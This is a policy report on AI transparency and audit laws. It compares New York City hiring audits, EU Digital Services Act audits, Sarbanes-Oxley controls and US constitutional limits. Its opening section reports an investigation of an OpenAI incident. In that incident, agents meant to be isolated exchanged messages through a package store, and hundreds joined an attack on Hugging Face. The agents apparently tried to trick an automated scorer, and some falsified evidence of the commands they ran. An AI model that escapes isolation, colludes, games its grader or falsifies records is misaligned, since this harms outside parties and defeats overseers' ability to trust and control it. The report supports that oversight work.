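METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal store of software packages. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

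KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI first said the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Outside investigators with access to the agents' reasoning added something important to this explanation when they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

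The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any attempts at concealment, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. It also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, although OpenAI has said agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the report did a good job but hardly addressed OpenAI's organizational failures.

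The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented outsiders from rerunning the model to see what made it join the attack or whether it would do so again.

The investigators started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way tends to leave out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They estimated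 that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also say that the later visits led them to revise the report significantly, so a two-day investigation would have produced a weaker account.

In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified evidence by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skillful tampering might have left no trace. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. An auditor in this position should use a model from a different developer for at least part of the analysis.

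OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report included more than 100 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. They state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry.

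No law required this investigation, and the incident fell below California's threshold for a mandatory report. The state's attorney general has since announced his own investigation, according to Mission Local.

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, investigators had most of the relevant transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but could not run the main model or examine how the behavior arose in training.

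A legislature could let a public agency start an investigation after a serious incident and set its questions. The legislature should also require the developer to preserve the model, its logs and the relevant training records. The developer could still shut the model down, as long as it kept a copy that investigators could run in a secure environment.

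## How mandated audits have worked

Developers in Illinois won't need an audit until 2028, so evidence on audit mandates has to come from other fields. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and auditors published their first reports on the largest online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2024. A US law on companies' financial controls allows a more direct comparison, because it requires some companies to make a public statement and others to be audited as well.

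### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using a covered hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate.

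The audit covers little else. The auditor doesn't have to look at age or disability, or check whether the people the tool prefers turn out to be better workers. A tool can't fail the audit, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The employer only has to publish a summary of the results.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. That fall, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked every document the students found. They also emailed the employers, which turned up two more audits.

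In all, 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had published the required notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) a notice.

### What the missing audits mean

The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such software, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

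Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how much weight it gives the tool's output, so two employers may use identical software and only one of them need an audit. Applicants and researchers can't see that weight, and the employer doesn't have to tell anyone that it considers itself exempt.

Employers also have a good reason to keep an audit private. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

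The published audits therefore probably overrepresent tools with good results. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in them, and only nine were below the 0.8 benchmark. Yet auditors interviewed for the companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it.

A drafter could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short declaration. The employer would name its hiring software, describe how staff use the output and explain any exemption it claims. The EU already asks something similar of providers that claim their listed systems are not high-risk.

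### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city had no public collection, so it took them hundreds of hours to find 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because that study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, and even a few low ratios could affect many reports.

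Missing data was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

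s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20.

Where an audit disclosed enough to make this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to one group. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still large enough to make a clean result doubtful.

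Some audits contained no information about real applicants. City rules let an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. Other auditors pooled records from several employers, which the rules allow, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data.

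### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State comptroller published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

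The city relied mainly on complaints, though applicants who don't know that software scored their applications are unlikely to complain. Complaining was also difficult. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the matter up with the employer.

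Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the city agreed to 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. The city said it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but this is hard to reconcile with its refusal to look for violations unless someone complains.

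### Audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with coverage because the European Commission publicly designates the platforms and search engines that need a yearly audit, so anyone can see whose report is missing. Auditors must examine a platform's compliance with dozens of duties, such as explaining why it removed a post, and the platform must publish the report. Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", which means enough evidence to state that the platform complied. A weaker standard, limited assurance, would let them say only that they had seen no sign of a breach.

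The platforms choose and pay their auditors. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, did 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm that also audits hiring tools in New York, audited Wikipedia.

Auditors gave most of their clients a negative overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found negative overall opinions for 84% of the platforms audited in the first year and 19 of the 23 audited in the second. A few failed duties can produce a negative overall opinion, so the opinions on individual duties are more informative. Of these, 11% were negative in the first year and 6% in the second.

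The exact figures vary by source. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found no outright failures at 11 of the first 19 platforms, but many cases of partial compliance. KPMG also audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing the system works.

The audits were most useful where they tested other disclosures. Platforms must publish reports on their content moderation, and Zornetta found that only 12 of the 19 fully met the basic version of this duty. Auditors found shortcomings at six others and could not reach a conclusion about LinkedIn. All of these companies knew that an auditor would check their reports. Without the audits, readers would have had little chance of telling which reports were inaccurate.

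### Duties without a benchmark

The act also contains much vaguer duties. Under Article 34, platforms must identify "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health, and under Article 35 they must take reasonable and effective measures against them. Nobody has settled what counts as an adequate assessment. In the second year, auditors gave clean opinions to 87% of platforms on the simple duty to keep risk-assessment documents, but to only 32% on the duty to assess the risks and 30% on the duty to reduce them. Few platforms failed outright, and most of the rest got a positive opinion with comments or no opinion at all.

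Albert reviewed the first 19 reports and concluded that auditors had mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure, and they typically recommended clearer policies and better records. In at least three reports, auditors advised platforms to clarify when a new feature requires its own risk assessment but didn't say whether any recent feature should have had one.

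*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how EY audited Facebook. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY copied the text of each duty into its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions of vague terms where they existed. Meta had defined handling complaints "without undue delay" as handling them within 72 hours. Users posted illegal content "frequently" once they had committed seven violations in a year, at which point Meta blocked them for 24 hours. EY could check whether Facebook followed these rules, but did not say whether the rules satisfied the law.

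Holznagel argues that auditors can't assess compliance with a law they refuse to interpret. Their interpretations would differ, but Holznagel considers that an advantage because public disagreement would help regulators and courts settle the law's meaning. This seems right, although few audit firms will volunteer to take the legal risk of interpreting the law for a client who can replace them. Regulators can reduce that risk by publishing benchmarks. For example, the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and KPMG expects auditors to use them as their main benchmark for that duty.

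Auditors were also cautious about algorithms. EY inspected the documents and code of YouTube's recommendation system to see whether they matched the company's public description. But EY wrote in its report that it does "not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how the platform's algorithms are designed, operated and monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. A legislature that wants an auditor to examine an AI system should expect them unless it prohibits them.

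### Breaches that auditors missed

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the breaches, which include selling users misleading blue checkmarks, keeping an unreliable archive of advertisements, and failing to give researchers access to public data. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer collect the data independently, and X's procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles.

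In August 2024, FTI had reached the opposite conclusion about researchers' access. Zornetta notes that FTI based this on a review of X's internal processes, even though the Commission had already issued preliminary charges on the same point. An auditor who interviewed rejected researchers or submitted a few test applications would probably have noticed the obstacles.

A court found another problem that an auditor had not criticized. The act requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram had one, but the apps kept switching users back to the profiled feed. An auditor could have discovered this by using the app for ten minutes. Civil society groups had complained about it, yet Holznagel found no criticism of it in EY's reports. In summary proceedings in October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the user's choice permanent.

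In other cases, auditors chose not to look for breaches. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, advised its members to withhold opinions in many cases where the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. EY withheld opinions on 14 provisions in its Facebook audit. Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in the act and points out that an investigation makes an independent opinion more valuable.

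FTI did not follow the coalition's advice. It gave negative opinions on parts of X's risk assessment and countermeasures. No other platform received a negative opinion on those duties in the first year. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audit system.

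One replacement is weak evidence for that. The only other platform to change auditors was AliExpress. Zornetta cites FTI as its new auditor, so AliExpress apparently hired the firm that X dropped. Still, X was free to replace a critical auditor with one that it could predict would stay silent. A law could require a company to explain such a change to the regulator and let the departing auditor respond.

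### A statement alone and a statement with an audit

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404(a), a listed company's managers must report each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. Such controls include requiring a second employee to approve large payments. Managers must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls and give a separate opinion.

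Small companies need only the managers' report. Congress permanently exempted those with less than about $75 million in publicly held shares from the audit in 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the exemption in 2020 to many companies with revenue below $100 million. Researchers can use the exemption to study what the audit adds.

In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) examined audit firms' records on companies with revenue of $1 billion or less. Auditors had discovered about three-quarters of the flaws that remained unfixed, usually by testing the controls. Companies also tended to rate a flaw as less serious than their auditors did. The three-quarters figure probably overstates the auditors' share of all discoveries somewhat, because companies had more time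 to fix the flaws they had found themselves, and fixed flaws were not counted.

In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) identified exempt companies that probably had ineffective controls but reported effective ones. They then compared the estimated cost of these failures from 2007 to 2014 with what exempt companies saved over the same period.

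| Effect of the exemption | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Earnings lost because companies did not fix their controls | $719 million |
| Fall in market value delayed because investors did not know | $935 million |

On these figures, exempt companies lost about $1.85 in earnings for every dollar they saved in fees. The $935 million should not be added to that loss, because it reflects how long share prices stayed too high, which hurt people who bought shares in the meantime and helped those who sold. Most exempt companies may well have gained from the exemption, since all of them saved on fees and only the minority with hidden weaknesses lost earnings.

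The estimate also depends on identifying unreported weaknesses, and companies with poor controls may have had low earnings for other reasons. Other studies are less favorable to the audit. William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson (2011) concluded that managers' reports combined with ordinary financial audits may be a cheaper way to expose weaknesses at small companies. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found that complying with section 404 as a whole reduced the market value of small ones.

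Managers do not always hide bad news. In SEC figures from the late 2010s, roughly 40% of the smallest listed companies reported ineffective controls, compared with fewer than 10% of larger ones. Small companies have more weaknesses to report, so their higher rate does not show that unaudited companies are more honest.

Auditors miss weaknesses too. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of control problems and found that only a minority had reported a weakness at the time. In a later study with Biyu Wu, they found that companies that had reported their weakness beforehand were more likely to be sued and to replace managers after a correction. Companies that reported were therefore worse off in some respects, much like New York employers who publish a low impact ratio.

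Several differences make it risky to apply these results to AI. Even an exempt company has an outside auditor check its accounts, and its executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. These safeguards give much more reason to trust its unaudited statement about controls than a developer's verbal disclosure, so an audit might add more in AI than it did here. But AI auditors lack the detailed standards and decades of practice that financial auditors have, so an AI audit might also find less. The $1.85 figure counts only earnings, while much of the harm from an AI system would fall on people outside the company. Bedard and Graham's finding that auditors discovered most flaws by testing does seem likely to apply to AI.

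### Telling a useful audit from audit-washing

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) links audit-washing to auditors who work under contract for the company they examine and may cater to its interests. The contract matters but can't fully explain audit-washing, because contracted auditors reported dozens of failures under the Digital Services Act.

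Auditors reported failures mainly where the law gave them something definite to check, such as whether a platform had sent a notice or published a figure. Someone drafting an audit requirement can therefore ask what result would count against the company and whether the planned evidence could produce it. For example, a bias audit based on random scores can't reveal bias in the tool, and an auditor who accepts the client's definition of "frequently" can't find it too generous.

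Even an audit that a company could have failed can mislead if the company exaggerates the result. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that an audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group or the number with missing data. A law could prohibit companies from advertising an audit without stating what the auditor examined.

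Regulators also need to check the auditors' work. In 2010, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises US auditors, reviewed 309 audits by large firms that covered internal controls. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion on those controls. These were experienced firms that had detailed standards to follow and knew they might be inspected. A new AI audit industry with no inspectors is unlikely to do better, and the Gujarat experiment suggests it could do much worse.

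A regulator with few staff can watch for the following signs and investigate where several occur together.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent reason | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few published reports | For 12 of 25 New York reports from 2023, researchers found no 2024 successor | The employer stopped using the tool | A signed statement of when it stopped |
| Identical results | Several employers' audits of HireVue tools contained many of the same figures | Pooled data | The number of records from each employer |
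| Opinions that are always clean | One New York auditor's published reports included "passed" but never "failed" | Clients did not publish failures | The auditor's unpublished reports |
| Narrow scope | Platform auditors gave no assurance on algorithms | Some duties don't depend on them | Tests of the algorithms that matter to each duty |
| Findings that return each year | Platforms still notified users late | A fix that takes time | A dated plan and a new test |

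Publication is easiest to monitor when a regulator keeps a list of everyone who must publish a report. Nobody can make such a list for New York, but the list of platforms designated under the Digital Services Act is public, so Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) could name the two platforms missing from the second round, Temu and the pornography site XNXX.

A long run of clean opinions from one auditor can be grounds for suspicion. If auditors as a group fail 10% of systems, the chance that one auditor would pass 30 in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The auditor may have unusually careful clients, so such a run is a reason to re-check a few of the audits rather than to punish anyone.

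Regulators should also investigate sudden changes in a platform's audit results. Wikipedia passed all 77 applicable requirements in its first audit, the best result of any platform. A year later, with the same auditor, about 23% of its audit opinions were negative, the highest share that year. Wikipedia is unlikely to have become that much worse in a year. More likely, the first audit was too lenient or the auditor changed its method, and the regulator should find out which report is reliable.

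Repeated findings are harder to interpret, because an auditor should keep reporting a failure that persists. Platforms must promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to appeal. The share of platforms that failed this duty rose from 15% in the first year to 43% in the second. Nine of 21 platforms failed in the second year, about six more than the year before, so the four newly audited platforms can't account for the whole increase. KPMG also found little evidence that platforms' fixes lasted. A regulator could set a deadline for fixing the problem after the first negative opinion, have the auditor repeat the test on that date, and fine the platform if it fails again.

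## Cost, confidentiality and legal limits

A thorough audit costs more than a written statement and lets outsiders see records a company would rather keep private. Companies can challenge either a disclosure duty or an audit duty in court, though on different grounds.

### What disclosures and audits cost

The most detailed cost figures for ordinary AI products come from a 2021 study of the draft AI Act by Andrea Renda and colleagues for the European Commission. Their example was a system that cost €170,000 to develop. The Commission published lower estimates with the draft. For audits in general, NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites an estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

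| Task | Estimate | Source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and user information for one EU high-risk system | About €8,000 | Renda and colleagues | The tests that produce the information |
| Conformity assessment of that system | €16,800 to €23,000 | Renda and colleagues | Fixing the faults it reveals |
| The same | €3,000 to €7,500 | European Commission | Fixing the faults it reveals |
| A new quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | Renda and colleagues | Savings for companies that already have one |
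| An AI audit | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | US Chamber of Commerce | The kind of audit and system |
| A limited frontier audit (AAL-1) | $300,000 to $600,000 | Brundage and colleagues | Very rough, with few real prices to go on |

Nobody seems to have published a reliable price for a New York bias audit. The calculation is simple, so most of the work is probably collecting applicants' records and dealing with missing data. There is no good figure for the cost of writing a frontier AI framework either, but it should be small compared with the cost of running the tests the framework describes.

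Disclosure and audits also share many costs. A developer that sends 2,000 test requests to a model pays for them whether it publishes the results or shows them to an auditor. An audit adds the auditor's fee and the time staff spend answering questions. Financial auditing offers a rough guide to this extra cost. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that when companies lost their exemption from the outside audit of internal controls, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. Those companies already had an auditor who knew their accounts, so a first AI audit could add more.

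Fixed costs are the main reason to think audits favor large companies. A small vendor needs much the same legal advice as a large one, and for the vendor of a single €170,000 product, a new quality management system could cost more than the product did. The usual response is to exempt small companies or give them lighter duties, which works reasonably well for frontier models. If an audit costs $1 million a year, a developer just above the Illinois threshold would pay 0.2% of its revenue. A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's audit tier would pay $3 million over three years, which is 6% of its $50 million in revenue but only 0.3% of the $1 billion it spent on AI.

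A vendor's size is a poor guide to the harm its hiring software can do, so it would be better to make the audit cheaper. Commenters to NTIA suggested shared audit standards, government help with compliance, and tools that let auditors query a dataset without receiving all of it. A regulator could also supply a standard set of test applications so that each vendor doesn't have to pay someone to design one.

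### Keeping secrets from rivals and from the public

Competitors could learn from a published document which data to collect, and thieves could learn how a developer protects its model weights. xAI argues in *xAI v. Bonta*, its challenge to California's training-data law, AB 2013, that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can read the same information without making it public, although an auditor with several clients might still leak it or lose it to hackers.

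Publication also generally ends a trade secret's legal protection. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property. It found that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising secrecy, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the government might disclose it. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. These cases suggest that requiring companies to file information confidentially is legally safer than forcing its publication.

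xAI makes this argument too, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. California replies that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The trial judge was also unimpressed and criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)).

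Lawmakers have several ways to protect secrets, and the public pays a different price for each.

| Protection | What it prevents | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Review on the company's premises | Documents leaving the building | Some depth, if the auditor has too little time there |
| Limits on notes and copies | Leaks from the auditor's files | A later examiner's chance to check the same evidence |
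| Redaction | Publication of sensitive passages | Details that readers need to judge the conclusion |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Rivals getting files from the state | An outside check on how well officials use them |

Illinois allows all four. According to Latham & Watkins, the audit report must name the people who worked on the audit and describe their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. These items should rarely contain trade secrets, so a legislature could prohibit companies from redacting them, except for names whose disclosure raises a genuine security concern. The developer must also keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the full text is at least preserved for a later investigation.

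The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact transparency reports to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms", according to Rep. Trahan's office. That wording is too broad, because much of a safety report describes how the developer prevents risks. A better rule would allow redactions only of passages that would help someone defeat a safeguard or copy valuable technology.

### Compelled statements and free speech

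Under US law, a government that makes a company publish information is regulating its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use to judge such laws:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
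- *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. A factual and uncontroversial disclosure need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The outcome of a case often depends on which standard of review the court applies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied strict scrutiny to several disclosure laws since 2024.

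| California law | What companies must state | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587 | How social media platforms moderate hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Strict | Ninth Circuit blocked it in 2024, and the state gave up the disputed parts in a 2025 settlement |
| Age-Appropriate Design Code | Risks that online services pose to children | Strict | Ninth Circuit blocked the assessments in 2024 |
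| SB 253 | Emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy | Intermediate | Ninth Circuit let it proceed in November 2026 |
| SB 253 | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Strict | Ninth Circuit found a likely violation in November 2026 |
| SB 261 | Climate-related financial risks | Strict | Same |
| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Intermediate, in the trial court | In force during xAI's appeal |

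In the social media case, the judges suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing policies, but they objected to making it report on politically disputed subjects in categories chosen by the state. In the children's case, they objected to making companies give opinions about which content is harmful. Companies would have sent those opinions to the attorney general in confidence, so keeping a document private doesn't necessarily avoid the free-speech problem.

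The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling of November 9, 2026 is the closest guide to how the court might treat frontier AI laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished factual reports of past emissions from climate-risk reports, which require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage. The court also thought the state could pursue its aims with less interference in speech, for example by encouraging voluntary reports.

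On this reasoning, a law could probably require a developer to say which tests it ran and how often the model failed. A duty to assess whether the model might cause a catastrophe is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it requires a prediction. California could reply that SB 53 lets developers describe their methods in their own words, and that the state can't by itself estimate an unreleased model's failure rate. That reply is reasonable, but the climate ruling makes it less certain that a court would accept it.

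Drafters can prepare for such a challenge. The court rejected California's claim that the climate laws prevented misleading statements, because the state had not shown that companies routinely made them. A legislature that wants to justify a law as preventing misleading claims about AI should therefore collect evidence of them before it votes, such as the Workado case and the unannounced framework changes that Zhu counted. It should also put factual duties and risk assessments in separate sections and state that each can stand alone. The trial court must now decide whether the valid part of SB 253 can survive without the rest. If it can't, California will probably lose the whole law for the time being.

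The appeal over AB 2013 could have wider effects. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law but wrote that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The climate ruling probably helps the state, because later Ninth Circuit panels normally have to follow it and training-data summaries are mostly factual.

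Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Courts in New York and Illinois would not have to follow the ruling, but companies would cite it. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in the case, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

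### The Colorado lawsuit

xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's 2024 act on high-risk AI. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, its first lawsuit against a state AI law under the Trump administration. xAI's suit relied on free speech and equal protection. The department argued that the act both compelled developers to discriminate and allowed discrimination that promoted diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* adds that the department also objected to the act's disclosure requirements as compelled speech.

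No court appears to have decided those questions. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved an agreement to pause the dispute. xAI would wait to seek an injunction until the state had adopted final rules for the act or any replacement. Colorado would not penalize violations before the injunction ruling or in the 14 days after it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

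Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes it as a shift from substantive duties toward transparency. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. But the state's rules were still a draft in late October, so xAI could still challenge the new law. The company and the department helped to weaken the law without winning a ruling, and other states may weigh the cost of a similar lawsuit when they draft their own laws.

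### Objections to inspection

An audit raises a different constitutional question because it compels a company to give access. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one without evidence of a violation, for example by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

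A few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, get less protection from government searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to add hotels to this group. It struck down a rule that let police demand guest registers on the spot, because hotel owners could not challenge a demand before being punished for refusing it. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than hotels, so a legislature should not count on courts treating it as closely regulated.

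The Fourth Amendment may still apply when private auditors conduct the audits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads under federal rules as government searches, although it upheld them as reasonable. The Illinois audit seems fairly safe from a challenge because the developer chooses the auditor and can restrict how the auditor handles documents. Evaluations under the ASSURE Act are more open to challenge because the state would assign the evaluators. The bill could reduce this risk by letting a developer ask a judge to review a disputed demand before having to pay a fine, except in an emergency.

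Continuous access might also lead to a property claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court found that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter it. But it said that government health and safety inspections would generally not count as takings, which should help a state defend giving safety evaluators access.

A law that requires the developer to publish an audit report raises the free-speech issue again, because the developer has to distribute criticism of itself. The regulator can avoid most of this problem by publishing the report on its own website.

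### What federal law could override

Congress can override state AI laws, and the two federal proposals would do so in different ways.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The final text should make clear that "new" duties include those in laws already in force. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Their attorneys general could also enforce the federal act, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than the state laws allow.

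For three years, the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development means whatever a developer does before deployment. The override would apply to state laws on developing models of any size, including a small hiring model, but not to state laws on what happens after release.

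| State or city rule | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier disclosure in California and New York | Overridden | Probably overridden for duties before release |
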